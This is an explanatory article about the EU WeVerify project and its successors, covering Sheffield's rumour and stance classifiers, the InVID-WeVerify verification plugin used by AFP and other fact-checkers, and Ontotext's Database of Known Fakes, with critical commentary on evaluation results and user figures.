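# Kalina Bontcheva and the WeVerify project: verification tools for journalists

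## The WeVerify project and Sheffield's text-analysis tools

WeVerify, short for "Wider and Enhanced Verification for You", was a European Union research project that built software for checking text, images and videos found online. It ran from 1 December 2018 to 30 November 2021 under grant 825297 of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. The budget was about €2.9 million, of which the EU covered up to €2.5 million. The software was mainly for journalists and fact-checkers, though the partners also hoped to reach human rights groups, media literacy teachers and ordinary citizens.

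Seven organisations shared the work. According to *WeVerify*, an announcement by DW Innovation, part of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Ontotext was the overall coordinator and the University of Sheffield was the technical coordinator. Ontotext, a Bulgarian software company, also built the project's database of debunks, which are published articles by fact-checkers showing that something is false or misleading. Sheffield wrote the text-analysis tools and received the largest share of the EU money, €462,500. CERTH, a Greek research centre, worked on images and video. The French news agency AFP was responsible for the browser plugin, and Athens Technology Center (ATC) contributed Truly Media, a commercial platform where newsroom teams check material together. Deutsche Welle ran the publicity and tested the results with AFP and EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels group that investigates disinformation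 campaigns.

Kalina Bontcheva, who heads Sheffield's research group on language processing, was WeVerify's Scientific Director, while Ontotext coordinated the project. According to the European Science-Media Hub's short biography, *Kalina Bontcheva*, she had earlier coordinated PHEME, one of the first projects to try machine learning on online disinformation. She was also scientific director of WeVerify's successor, vera.ai, which ran from September 2022 to September 2025, according to EU DisinfoLab. She then chaired Working Group 1 for the EU's Code of Practice on the Transparency of AI-Generated Content, and signed the draft that the European Commission (2026) published for comment in March 2026.

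### Four steps, and who decides

The consortium's final report, available on the EU's research portal CORDIS as *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, divides verification into four steps. A journalist starts with the content and its source, checking whether a photo is old or edited and whether the website has a record of publishing falsehoods. The journalist then looks at how the item spread. For this, the partners gathered data from Twitter, Telegram and CrowdTangle, a tool for following public social media posts, and mapped the communities sharing an item. *WeVerify* (Teyssou, Sarris and colleagues, 2019) includes one such map, centred on an account of Suavelos, a French white supremacist group.

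The third step is debunking, where somebody publishes the evidence and tries to reach the people who shared the claim. The team built a working prototype of a debunking bot for this step. An authorised user could point it at a link, keyword or hashtag, and it would offer fact-checks as an alternative reading. In the last step, the debunk goes into the Database of Known Fakes so that the next journalist who meets the claim doesn't have to repeat the work.

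Bontcheva wanted people, not software, to make the final decisions. In her October 2019 slides, *WeVerify*, she wrote that the rumour tool was meant to "assist journalists through automated analysis", and she closed by warning that AI algorithms contain implicit bias "and thus need oversight". She also argued that if the law made platforms responsible for removing disinformation, they would over-censor to avoid liability, so it would be better to limit the spread of false content than to ban it. But she did not think platforms could police themselves, since her team had helped BuzzFeed journalists uncover 45 bot accounts that Twitter had missed.

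This position is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the quality of the machine's suggestions, because a journalist on deadline may well accept a coloured label even when she is free to ignore it.

### Rating a rumour

In research on Sheffield's rumour tool, a rumour is a claim that nobody can confirm or refute when it is posted. Karmakharm, Aletras and Bontcheva (2019) argue in *Journalist-in-the-Loop* that manual checking cannot keep up with social media and that machine learning often fails on new rumours. They add that journalists gather evidence about new rumours every day, but none of it goes back into their tools. The team built a prototype to feed that evidence back, with money from WeVerify and a Google fund for news projects.

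The journalist pastes in the address of a tweet. The tool fetches the tweet, its replies and the author's profile. Each reply gets a stance label: it supports the tweet, denies it, questions it or merely comments. A neural network then rates the tweet as true, false or unverified, and the page colours it green, red or grey, with a stronger colour where the network is more certain. (For Karmakharm and colleagues an automatic stance classifier was still a plan; the project overview of the same autumn has one already at work.)

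The rating comes from a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries a memory of the earlier words forward. It has three inputs:

- the words of the tweet
- a list of terms that recur in false rumours
- the proportions of replies that support the tweet, deny it or stay neutral, with questions and comments both counted as neutral

An "attention" layer uses the list of recurring terms to weight each word of the tweet. The recurrent layer reduces the weighted words to ten numbers. A final layer uses these numbers and the reply proportions to select one of the three ratings.

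The journalist can overrule the result, and the tool encourages her to give evidence when she does. She can also correct the stance labels on the replies. The tool stores these judgements immediately and uses them in later rounds of training, subject to a vote. Each tweet takes its most common label, provided that label has at least 50% of the votes. If five journalists rate a tweet and three choose "false", one "true" and one "unverified", the tweet enters the training data as false, with 60% of the votes. If they split two, two and one, no label has more than 40% and the system drops the tweet. The published rule sets no minimum number of votes, so one journalist's vote is enough to decide a label. Karmakharm and colleagues intended to weight annotators by their credibility later.

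The published test was small. It used data from RumourEval 2017, a public competition built on 325 Twitter threads about eight events, such as the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. The network was trained on 272 threads and tested on 28. It rated 60.7% of the test threads correctly, compared with 57.1% for each of the two best competing systems. It scored 0.616 against 0.558 on F1, which combines how often a label is correct when assigned and how many of the true cases are found.

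But the test had only 28 rumours, so those accuracies mean that the tool got 17 right and its nearest competitors got 16. Always guessing the most common label would have got 12 right. The 95% confidence interval for the tool's accuracy runs from roughly 42% to 76%. The tool probably beats guessing, but the test is too small to show that it beats the other systems. Since it misjudged 11 of the 28 rumours, users should be able to override its judgments.

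The more interesting idea was that journalists' corrections would improve the model. Karmakharm and colleagues had some reason to expect this, since earlier Sheffield research had found that ten labelled examples from a new rumour could raise accuracy by at least 10%. But they did not measure the effect in the tool. A later multilingual version, GATE Cloud's *Multilingual Rumour veracity classifier*, uses a newer language model and, according to its description, was again trained on the RumourEval 2017 set.

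### When most replies are just comments

The rumour network takes stance labels as input, and Bontcheva also treated them as a sign of whether people believe a rumour, and therefore whether anyone needs to debunk it. In *Measuring What Counts*, Scarton, Silva and Bontcheva (2020) re-examined the results of two RumourEval competitions and found that the usual ways of scoring a stance classifier reward the wrong thing.

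Most replies are comments, the least useful kind for judging a rumour. They made up 66% of replies in the 2017 data and 72% in the 2019 data. Denials are among the most useful, because false rumours tend to attract more of them, but they made up only 7% of replies in the 2017 data. A program that labelled every reply in the 2017 test "comment" would be 74.2% accurate but useless to a journalist. The winning system was 78.4% accurate, but it missed every denial.

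The organisers of the 2019 competition switched to macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four stances. This only partly helps, because a system can make up for a terrible score on one stance with good scores on the others. One 2017 system recognised about 1% of denials, yet it would have ranked first by macro-F1.

Scarton and colleagues proposed several replacements and considered two the most reliable. The first is the geometric mean of recall, where recall is the share of a stance's replies that the system finds. This is the fourth root of the product of the four recalls, so a system with recalls of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0 scores zero, even though its ordinary average is 0.5. The second is a weighted F score that penalises missed replies more than false alarms and gives supporting and denying replies a weight of 0.40 each, questions 0.15 and comments 0.05.

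The rankings changed a good deal. NileTMRG was the best 2017 system on both measures, though it had come fifth on accuracy with 70.9%, below the program that always outputs "comment". Among the 2019 systems, eventAI moved from third place to first.

One objection to the weighted score is that somebody has to choose the weights. When Scarton and colleagues tried weights taken from two competing systems, the highest score went to a classifier that recognised only 6% of supporting replies. They preferred their own weights but acknowledged that finding the best ones needs more research. The geometric mean avoids this problem because it has no weights.

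In the rumour tool, a stance classifier that never detected denials would give the rumour network data in which nobody appears to object.

### Sorting COVID-19 claims

During the pandemic, fact-checkers published thousands of debunks, and journalists wanted to know which subjects the false claims were about. *Classification aware neural topic model for COVID-19 disinformation categorisation* (Song, Petrak and colleagues, 2021) presents the Sheffield team's classifier for sorting these claims by topic. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network had already checked whether the claims were true, so the classifier was not designed to do that.

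There are ten categories: the actions of public authorities, the spread of the disease, medical advice and self-treatment, prominent people, conspiracies, how the virus passes between people, its origins, public reaction, vaccines and treatments, and "other". Volunteers at an online hackathon labelled the examples. At first, two people labelling the same claim agreed only 51% of the time. The team discarded all labels from the two least reliable annotators and any label given with low confidence, which left 1,293 debunks and raised agreement to 73%.

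The classifier combines BERT, a widely used language model, with a topic model that looks for clusters of related words. It put 63.3% of claims in the right category, compared with 58.8% for BERT alone and 19.4% for always guessing the largest category. Song and colleagues pointed out that this is higher than the 51% agreement among their volunteers before cleaning. But they trained and tested the model on the cleaned labels, so the 73% agreement after cleaning seems the fairer comparison. Performance also varied by category, with an F1 score of about 80 out of 100 for medical advice and 25 for public reaction.

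Even so, a rough classifier is useful for studying trends. The team ran it on 7,609 debunks from the first half of 2020 and found that conspiracy theories were the most common category at the start of the year, and that claims about public authorities overtook them soon after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. AFP and First Draft could both use the classifier. First Draft trained journalists in verification and wanted to find subjects on which people were searching for credible information and not getting it.

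### The Verification Assistant

Most users of Sheffield's text tools access them through the Verification Assistant, part of the project's browser plugin. The Assistant first appeared during WeVerify and grew considerably under vera.ai. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes its current form.

A user submits the address of an article or post, or uploads an image or video. For a web page, a server in Sheffield extracts the text, images, videos and links, and the plugin sends these to a range of services at the same time. Some services search for earlier debunks of the same claim and check the site and every link on the page against lists of known sources. A site on a list of unreliable sources gets a "Warning", one that has only come up in a debunk gets a "Mention", and fact-checking sites get their own label.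 For social media links, the check covers the individual account, since a verdict on the whole of X would be useless. Another service collects the people, places and organisations in the text into a word cloud, with a short encyclopaedia entry for each.

The Assistant also keeps the stance classifier. When the user submits a YouTube video, it fetches the top ten comments with their replies and labels each comment by its attitude to the video's title. Milner and colleagues describe no equivalent of the earlier rating of true, false or unverified.

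The user instead gets five "credibility signals", which vera.ai added. A separate classifier produces each one, and the scores below come from tests on benchmark data.

| Signal | What the classifier looks for | F1 score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Nine ways of framing a story, such as health or crime | 59.9, averaged over nine languages |
| Genre | Objective reporting, opinion or satire | 49.2, averaged over nine languages |
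| Persuasion techniques | 23 techniques, such as loaded language | 23.7, averaged over nine languages |
| Subjectivity | Sentences that express opinion or emotion | 74 (German), 78 (English), 87 (Turkish) |
| Machine-generated text | Passages that a language model probably wrote | 84.8 for the best model |

The interface highlights the sentences behind each signal, and for most signals users can set a slider for how confident the classifier must be before it marks anything. Gauges also show overall percentages for subjectivity and machine generation, but there is no combined score for the article. Milner and colleagues compare the signals to a nutrition label, which leaves the decision to the reader.

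The persuasion score is very low, partly because macro-F1 counts rare techniques as heavily as common ones. A measure that pools all the decisions gives 41.8, which is still weak for a tool that highlights passages in a journalist's text.

*Evaluation report* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025) describes two years of testing by AFP and others under vera.ai. Early on, testers noticed that the extracted text sometimes contained stray computer code and that the persuasion labels did not point to particular passages. The genre classifier performed poorly on ordinary news stories that mix fresh reporting with background and quotations, and it sometimes based its answer on a photo caption. The Assistant also flagged the common journalistic practice of repeating a headline in a story's opening line as a persuasion technique.

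The detector for machine-written text had the most awkward fault. An AFP fact-checker used it while checking whether a Russian website was a real news outlet. The gauge showed the text as 0% machine-generated, yet the page highlighted several sentences as suspicious because of a separate sentence-level score of 55.46% that the user could not see. The detector did well on a Facebook post from the Philippines, giving it a score of 76%, in line with about a dozen other detectors.

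In June 2025 the evaluators gave ten media professionals and researchers a Spanish article about a supposed ban on almond milk, which ChatGPT had written for the test. The participants were suspicious but undecided. The Assistant correctly identified the text as machine-generated and picked out appeals to authority and fear, which helped them refine their conclusions, but they found the amount of information overwhelming. Some tried it on their own organisations' news stories and began to wonder whether persuasion techniques signal deceit, since an honest report of something improbable also has to persuade people. They didn't regard machine-written text as strong evidence of deception either, because people also use AI to save time.

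But they preferred clues that supported their own investigation, with guidance on how to read them, to an overall conclusion from the Assistant. Bontcheva had argued for a similar approach in 2019. Milner and colleagues describe a later version that fixes some problems by linking each persuasion technique to its sentence and adding pop-ups that explain what the classifiers measure. In a survey at a 2025 fact-checking conference, 72 respondents gave the Assistant an average of 3.56 out of 5.

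Extraction errors may matter more in daily use. In 2025, users sent 18,106 requests from the Assistant's page, and 30.82% of them ended in an error while the server was trying to extract the content. Some of these requests probably contained wrong addresses, but news sites and social platforms also keep changing their layout and restricting access. Milner and colleagues call a lasting fix for this their main engineering challenge.

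### The 20% target

WeVerify aimed for its AI verification components to improve accuracy by more than 20% over the state of the art. In the final report on CORDIS, the consortium stated that it had met or exceeded this target for most of the components it developed or extended. It did not name the components, identify the earlier systems it had compared them with, or specify whether 20% meant percentage points or a relative gain. It referred readers to its scientific papers for details.

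Neither of the Sheffield classifiers discussed above reached the target when compared with the best competing system, even on the more generous relative reading. The rumour network's accuracy was about 6% higher than that of the best competing systems, and its F1 score about 10% higher. The COVID-19 classifier's accuracy was about 8% higher than BERT's. The gains over weaker systems were larger. The rumour network was 21% more accurate than one of the other systems in its test, and the COVID-19 classifier was 31% more accurate than an older topic model called SCHOLAR. The consortium may have had comparisons like these in mind, but these weaker systems were hardly the state of the art, since better ones were in the same table.

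The claim could still be true of other components. CORDIS's *Wider and Enhanced Verification for You* lists many papers on video retrieval and image tampering, as well as a final evaluation report. For the rumour network, a gain of more than 20% over the best rivals would have meant getting at least 20 of the 28 test rumours right instead of 17.

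## The browser plugin and how fact-checkers used it

Denis Teyssou and Jean-Michel Leung of AFP's Medialab, the news agency's research and development team, wrote the first versions of the plugin during InVID, an EU project on checking online video that ran from 2016 to 2018. The open release came on 12 July 2017, according to InVID's published version history. WeVerify took over the plugin and released a redesigned version in June 2019.

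The plugin is free. After adding it to Chrome, a journalist can pick a tool from its menu or right-click a picture on a web page to send it directly to a tool.

### What InVID built and what WeVerify added

Many of the plugin's basic tools date from the InVID project. The InVID version could already split a video into keyframes, search for earlier copies of an image, magnify and flip a picture, read metadata and look for signs of editing. It could also search Twitter down to the minute, which helps journalists find the first eyewitness pictures after an event. Another tool summarised the conditions for reusing a video and helped the journalist contact the uploader.

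WeVerify gave the plugin text recognition, the social network analysis used to map who shared a story, the Verification Assistant, and searches for existing fact-checks, including a link to the Database of Known Fakes. Text recognition was still in progress when Teyssou and colleagues described the project in October 2019. They wanted it for memes and online adverts, where the words are part of the picture, so a journalist can't copy them into a translation service.

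CheckGIF arrived at around the same time. It turns a doctored image and the original into a short animation so that readers can see what changed. The plugin's current Chrome Web Store listing, *Fake news debunker InVID WeVerify VeraAI*, credits CheckGIF to EnVisu4, a separate project of the International Fact-Checking Network.

AFP's Medialab has developed every version of the plugin and still maintains it. *AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals/DBKF final release and integration with AI platforms* (Teyssou, Porcellini et al., 2025) reports ten releases between April 2024 and August 2025. Simple tools such as the magnifier run in the user's browser, while heavier jobs such as keyframe extraction run on the partners' servers.

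### Checking a video from start to finish

On 7 May 2025, during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, an Indonesian-language post on X said the two countries were in open war and included a six-second clip of an explosion levelling buildings along a street. AFP investigated the post, searching with keyframes from the clip, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried the findings in *Fact check* (2025). AFP's *How we work* names the plugin as a tool its fact-checkers use for this kind of search.

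In the plugin, such a check begins with the Keyframes tool. The journalist pastes in the video's address or uploads a saved copy. The software splits the video into shots, which are uncut stretches of footage, and picks out frames to represent them. Still frames are necessary because reverse image search engines compare pictures, not whole videos. If the first set is too small, she can ask for more.

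For YouTube videos, the plugin can also run a quicker search using the four thumbnails that YouTube supplies. This can show whether somebody has posted the same video before. The keyframes come from the footage itself, though, so they give the search engines more material to match.

The journalist then sends a frame to several search engines, including Google, Yandex, TinEye and Baidu. Each has its own index, so a copy missing from one may appear in another. If she suspects that someone mirrored the video to hide its origin, she can flip the frame back before searching.

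AFP's search led to longer footage that CNBC International had uploaded to YouTube on 2 August 2021. This refuted the post, because a video already online in 2021 can't show an event from May 2025. The upload date didn't establish when the explosion happened, since broadcasters often republish old footage. AFP also matched the scene to Google Maps images of a Beirut street. The clip showed the 2020 explosion at Beirut's port.

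The search engine supplied an earlier copy, and a person then had to work out what it proved. If the search had found nothing, the journalist would have learned very little, because the clip might have been new or the engines might have missed older copies.

An earlier copy can also reveal what was cut from a video. In a 2019 demonstration, Teyssou and colleagues ran a keyframe search on a propaganda video about Guy Verhofstadt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament. They did not identify the video, but it was probably one that the Hungarian government's spokesman had tweeted the previous autumn, accusing Verhofstadt of wanting more migration. Euronews' *Hungarian government sponsored video takes aim at Belgian MEP views on migration* (2018) traced the clip to a 2014 interview in which he was asked whether immigration was good or bad for Europe. His full answer began "We need migration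 but". The footage was real, and a journalist would need the original interview to see how the video had misused it.

### Metadata and forensic filters

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or video. A camera may record the date, its settings and the location. If the file includes coordinates, the plugin links to the spot on a map. Metadata can settle a question in seconds when a journalist has the original file from an eyewitness.

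Metadata is much less useful for a picture copied from social media, because platforms usually strip most of it out when someone uploads a file. Missing metadata is therefore not a sign that a picture is fake. A plausible date does not prove that a photo is genuine either, since the camera's clock may be wrong and anyone can edit the fields with free software.

Since August 2025 the plugin has also read C2PA data, a signed record of where a file came from and, in some cases, whether an AI tool made it. *InVID*, a guide to the plugin by the investigative group Bellingcat, explains that the signature breaks if someone alters the pixels or the record. A broken signature shows that something has changed, but the change may be harmless.

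The forensic filters examine the picture itself. A photo straight from a camera tends to have consistent noise and compression. A part pasted in from another image may have a different pattern, and the filters highlight the mismatch. In 2019, Teyssou and colleagues gave the example of a doctored picture of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 Parkland school shooting, that appeared to show her tearing up the US constitution. The filters marked the suspect areas in red.

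A journalist can see from a red patch where to look, but not what was there before or why it changed. The patch can also be wrong. In the vera.ai evaluation, Teyssou and colleagues recorded false positives on two of AFP's own photographs, one of the actor Gérard Depardieu in Marseille and one from the Olympic Games. The Olympic picture was in HEIF, a format that Apple promotes. Image forensics developed around the older JPEG format, and the evaluators warned that newer formats and heavy compression make traces of manipulation harder to read. Among the successes, two of the newer filters exposed a fake picture of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

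Even a perfect filter would have found no alterations in the Beirut footage, because only the caption was false. Reverse search is far more useful for miscaptioned footage because it can find the original. It is less useful for synthetic images, which may have no original to find.

### How many people use it

The project partners have published several user figures, which don't all measure the same thing. The 2019 figure comes from Teyssou and colleagues' project paper, and the 2022 figures come from DW Innovation's *WeVerify Recap*. Teyssou and colleagues took the 2025 figure from Chrome Web Store data, and the latest figure comes from Milner and colleagues.

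| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | over 13,600 | People who had downloaded and used the plugin up to then |
| February 2022 | 57,000 | Weekly users |
| February 2022 | 71,000 | Monthly users |
| September 2025 | 150,000 | Active users per week |
| March 2026 | over 140,000 | "Users", with no period given |

Based on the two weekly figures, which are the best pair to compare, use appears to have grown to about 2.6 times its earlier level in three and a half years. The slightly lower number for 2026 probably does not reflect a decline, since it is a rounded minimum and may have been out of date by publication.

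A running total of installations includes everyone who tried the plugin once and removed it. An active-user figure leaves out most of those people, but it may still include browsers where the plugin is installed and never opened. This may have happened in 2022, when the weekly figure was 80% of the monthly one. If both figures counted only people who had opened the plugin, most monthly users would have been checking something nearly every week, which seems high for a specialist tool. Someone who has the plugin on two computers may also be counted twice.

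Both kinds of figure include people who are not fact-checkers. Anyone can install the plugin, and its users include researchers, teachers, police and human rights workers. According to Bellingcat, the plugin can search debunks from more than 160 organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network. If all 150,000 weekly users worked at 160 organisations, each would need an average of over 900 staff, and most fact-checking teams are far smaller.

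### What users thought of it

The 2025 survey in which 72 people rated the Verification Assistant also covered the rest of the plugin. AFP's Medialab launched the survey in late June at GlobalFact, the main annual conference for fact-checkers. According to Teyssou and colleagues, the respondents were fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and investigators who work with public sources.

Average satisfaction was 3.94 out of 5, and 60 of the 72 respondents were satisfied or very satisfied. Ease of use scored 4.18 and trust in the results 3.83. It seems healthy that trust was slightly lower than satisfaction, since people are supposed to double-check the tool's results.

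Keyframes were the most popular feature, with a score of 4.44, and 47 respondents named them as the most useful in their daily work. The plugin had offered them since 2017, although vera.ai had been working on a better version. CheckGIF scored 3.51, while the detectors for AI-made images and video and the tool that estimates a photo's location all scored lower. The newer tools also had fewer ratings, and some respondents may not have needed them yet.

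These results are encouraging, but the plugin's makers surveyed people who already used it, so anyone who had tried it and given up was unlikely to be included. Many respondents worked for AFP, which makes the plugin, or for Deutsche Welle, another project partner. Others came from Al Jazeera, the German news agency dpa, France 24, and the fact-checking sites Lead Stories and Myth Detector, so professional use extended beyond the consortium. Teyssou and colleagues described the ratings as a measure of perceived usefulness, not of quality. The survey did not test whether people reached more correct conclusions with the plugin than without it.

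Bellingcat's guide is more independent. Its maintainer went through each tool and last checked the page in October 2025. The guide recommends registering for the advanced features, but reports that the fact-check search returned nothing for the example queries and that a tool for archiving web pages didn't appear to work. It warns that keyframes, metadata and reverse searches don't automatically confirm that a video is authentic, and that users may mistake a partial match for proof. The advice is practical and comes from an organisation that does investigations, but the guide is not a controlled test.

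In 2021 the plugin won a first prize in the US Paris Tech Challenge, awarded by the Global Engagement Center, a US State Department office that worked against foreign propaganda. *InVID-WeVerify verification plugin*, a page by CEDMO, a Central European group that studies disinformation, quotes the Poynter Institute calling the plugin "one of the most powerful tools for spotting misinformation online". Poynter isn't completely independent of the plugin, since it is home to the International Fact-Checking Network, whose projects have contributed tools to it.

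### Training and the team version

Users can run a reverse search in a few clicks, but they need practice to interpret the result. The June 2019 redesign added a classroom section, interactive exercises and a video tutorial for each tool. The classroom pages give teachers examples of manipulated images and videos, with explanations. By April 2026, the interface was available in ten languages, up from four in the version CEDMO described.

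The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, later joined the training effort. EBU's *And that's a wrap!* lists workshops for its members, video tutorials, and a handbook on the legal and ethical duties of people who build or use AI-based fact-checking tools.

The plugin suits one person checking one item, while Truly Media, which ATC and Deutsche Welle provide, is for teams. Teyssou and colleagues explain that a newsroom can set up live streams of posts filtered by place, time, source or language, then drag the interesting ones into a shared collection. The team works through a checklist for each item and can discuss it in a chat alongside, while the platform records every change to the notes. During a breaking story, this may keep two reporters from both spending an hour checking the same video.

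Newsrooms have to apply for access to Truly Media. By the end of vera.ai, Truly Media had its own versions of several of the plugin's tools, including keyframe extraction. It also had a synthetic speech detector, which the EBU listed only for Truly Media.

### Dependence on platforms and search engines

The plugin can only analyse content it can access, and Facebook has been a recurring problem. In the 2019 redesign, users had to log in to Facebook before the plugin could analyse public videos there, and several people in the 2025 survey complained that it would not load certain links, especially from Facebook. Users can often get round this by saving the video and uploading the file, but that takes time and may lose the date, the comments and other context.

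Social network analysis, one of WeVerify's main additions to the plugin, fared worse because it needs thousands of posts rather than one. It stopped working within two years of the project's end. In July 2023, X (formerly Twitter) closed the data access that the tool relied on, and Teyssou and colleagues write that the tool then "became obsolete". Meta shut down CrowdTangle, the other main source, in August 2024.

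AFP rebuilt the tool around data that users collect themselves. It accepts old CrowdTangle exports and files from Zeeschuimer, a University of Amsterdam browser extension that records posts from X or TikTok as the user scrolls past them. It can then look for accounts that share the same links or hashtags in a coordinated way. This works around the closed access, but a sample of posts from one person's browser is much weaker evidence of how a story spread than a systematic download.

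Reverse image search is still available, but it has changed. Kellett (2026) gives Google's own account in *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation*. Google launched Search by Image in 2011 partly to help people find where a photo came from and where else it had appeared. In 2025 it combined Lens, its image recognition tool, with AI Mode, which answers questions in conversation. AI Mode breaks an image search into dozens of smaller queries to analyse the whole scene. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Images Results With Lens To AI Mode* that, by November 2026, a Lens button in Google's image results led users to AI Mode or to an AI-written overview.

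A description of the scene can help someone identify a building or buy a lamp, but a fact-checker usually needs to find the same image on an older page. For the Beirut clip, an AI answer correctly describing an explosion in a city would not have disproved the false claim.

In *No Exact Matches Found*, Hunter (2026), who writes for the investigation training company OSINT Combine, ran a reverse image search on a photo taken in Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine. Google Lens found no exact matches and suggested that the image might be unique. Google's AI Mode confidently gave the wrong location, while Yandex found the same file in three sizes on several websites. One photo searched from Australia in September 2026 doesn't show that Yandex is better in general. Hunter found that exact matching still works, but that Google increasingly puts recognition and AI answers first. This seems to strengthen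 the case for sending a frame to several engines, as the plugin does.

According to Microsoft's *Search APIs*, the company retired its public Bing search services for software developers on 11 August 2025. This probably did not break the plugin's Bing search, because InVID designed the reverse search to open ordinary results pages in new browser tabs. But it would make it harder for AFP to gather Bing's results inside the plugin and compare them automatically.

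The plugin also depends on services run by its partners. The part users see is open source, but Bellingcat points out that some of the services behind it are not, so an outside developer could not copy the code and keep everything running. AFP monitors the connections to detect when a partner's service fails. It dropped Firefox support because maintaining two sets of code was too much work, but it hopes to restore that support. AFP has promised to keep the plugin free and to continue developing it without vera.ai's funding. Version 0.90 came out in April 2026.

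## The Database of Known Fakes

The Database of Known Fakes (DBKF), which Ontotext built, lets journalists look up whether a fact-checking organisation has already dealt with a suspicious claim, image or video. They can search it on its own website or through the browser plugin.

### The same claims keep coming back

False stories often return long after someone has refuted them. In 2021, the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita debunked a fake picture that appeared to show Alexei Navalny giving a Nazi salute. In their evaluation report, Teyssou and colleagues describe how it spread again after Navalny died in prison in February 2024. Fact-checkers had to debunk it a second time. An image search led them to the original photo of an anti-immigration rally in Moscow, in which someone had replaced a man's face with Navalny's to make the fake.

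Singh, Bontcheva and Scarton (2021), in *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked*, measured how often fact-checkers debunk claims that another organisation has already debunked. They collected 10,381 COVID-19 debunks that members of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) published in 2020. For each claim, software searched for others with similar wording, and a language model then scored how close they were in meaning. A match counted only if its score passed a strict threshold and a different organisation had published the other debunk earlier.

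The search found 1,070 debunks, or 10.3% of the total, that repeated another organisation's work. In 884 matched pairs, the two debunks appeared within a week of each other, so the second fact-checker may have been well into the work when the first published. Other claims lasted much longer. In March 2020, fact-checkers in Spain debunked the claim that an alkaline diet eliminates the coronavirus. Others debunked it in Indonesia and the United States about a month later, in Turkey in September and in Brazil in December.

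Language seems to be part of the problem, since 627 of the 1,070 repeats had no earlier debunk in the same language. But the other 443 did have one, so translation alone would not have prevented them.

Nobody checked the matches by hand, and some pair claims that are only similar. For example, the software matched "Vitamin C can cure coronavirus" with "Vitamin C prevents coronavirus", though a fact-checker would need partly different evidence to refute each one. The 10.3% therefore probably includes some claims that are related but not the same, although the strict threshold may also have excluded real repeats.

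Singh and colleagues regard repeated debunking as a waste of scarce resources. Some repetition is surely worthwhile, since readers in Brazil need an article in Portuguese. But a Brazilian fact-checker who knew about the Spanish article could have started from its evidence.

### What an entry contains

Tagarev, Bozhanova and colleagues (2021), in *Tackling Multilinguality and Internationality in Fake News*, explain the structure of the database with a story that an immigrant had destroyed a statue in Italy. The entry has four main parts:

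- the claim, a short statement that an immigrant destroyed the statue
- the appearances, which are links to three tweets that made the claim
- the debunk, an article that refutes the claim and explains what really happened
- the evidence, which consists of links to outside material supporting that explanation

The claim and the debunk follow ClaimReview, a standard format that many fact-checkers use so that software can read their verdicts. Ontotext added the appearances and the evidence as separate items. In the 2021 data, the average debunk had about two appearances and eleven pieces of evidence, so the next journalist can check the reasoning without finding the material again.

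The database keeps links and descriptions, along with text that the software extracts for searching. It usually doesn't keep copies of the images and videos themselves, because of concerns about the right to store and distribute other people's material.

People often delete posts that fact-checkers have debunked, so when the software first finds an appearance, it sends the page to a web archive and records both addresses. According to Tagarev and colleagues, social media posts often disappear within months, but their owners rarely ask an archive to remove its copy. Users can therefore usually still see the original.

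### VeriChain

The original plan also included a blockchain called VeriChain. A blockchain is a shared ledger whose entries are mathematically linked, which makes it hard to change an old entry unnoticed. In their 2019 project overview, Teyssou and colleagues acknowledged that a blockchain is poorly suited to storing large amounts of data, so the debunks would stay in an ordinary database. Each time a professional gave a verdict, the system would write a short record to VeriChain containing three keys: one for the verifier, one for the content and one for the verdict.

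Suppose a fact-checker rates a video as false, and someone with access to the database later changes the rating to true. The new rating would not match the VeriChain record, so a user who compared the two would notice the change. But this comparison only detects changes, so it would not catch a rating that was wrong from the start.

It is unclear how much of the blockchain the partners built. CORDIS lists two versions of a "Blockchain Database of Known Fakes" among the project's deliverables, with at least three partners taking part in the network. But the descriptions are plans, and they leave open whether the ledger would be public or private. In the final report on CORDIS, the consortium included the blockchain among its objectives but left it out of its account of the finished database. Tagarev and colleagues do not mention it in their 2021 paper, nor do Teyssou and colleagues when they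 describe the database's components in their 2025 report on the final tools.

The public database may therefore not use VeriChain, though the partners have not confirmed this or reported abandoning it. Most journalists would probably lose little without VeriChain, since they can follow the link to the original fact-check and compare the verdicts themselves.

### Searching by keyword

The simplest search is for a word or phrase. Users can sort the results by relevance or date and filter them by language, author, fact-checking organisation, publication date, place and concept. Someone studying false claims about 5G, for example, could pick out those that circulated in German during a particular month.

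The software links each concept to Wikidata, a public database that records the names of people, places and things in many languages. If two people share a name, a keyword search returns both. Tagarev (2025), in *Database of Known Fakes*, explains that a concept search can separate them and can find the same person across languages.

The automatic tags contain errors. On English texts, 74% of the concepts that Ontotext's tagger marked were exactly right, compared with 66% for spaCy, a widely used open-source tool, and 59% for Google's service. The tagger, which Ontotext used to mark places, worked only in English in 2021, so filtering by place left out debunks in other languages. The company has since developed a multilingual model for linking names and concepts.

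### Searching by image

The image search uses near-duplicate detection, which CERTH developed. The software turns each picture into a vector, a long list of numbers describing what it looks like. Two copies of a photo should have similar vectors even if somebody has cropped or compressed one of them. When a user submits a picture, the software calculates its vector, finds the closest ones in its index and returns the debunks linked to them. It can do the same for videos.

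Nobody can recreate a picture from its vector. The system can therefore recognise a picture that it does not store, but it has to send the user to a link to see it. (The plugin later used near-duplicate detection to reuse results from its detector for AI-made images.)

The index includes pictures from the evidence as well as the false posts, so a match doesn't mean a picture is fake. A search might lead to a genuine photo, like the one of the Moscow rally that fact-checkers used to expose the Navalny fake. The user has to read the debunk to find out which kind of picture matched.

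Many debunks also have no picture to match against. In 2021 the database had 32,220 debunks but only 9,774 links to images and 9,866 to videos.

### Searching in several languages

The multilingual search is meant for the problem Singh and colleagues found, where an earlier debunk exists but is in another language. The 2021 version first identifies the language of the query. If it is one of the database's eight main languages, a model called M2M-100 translates the query into the other seven. The software then searches for all eight versions together and ranks the results by relevance. M2M-100 can translate between languages such as Spanish and German without going through English, which is useful because many false claims don't start in English.

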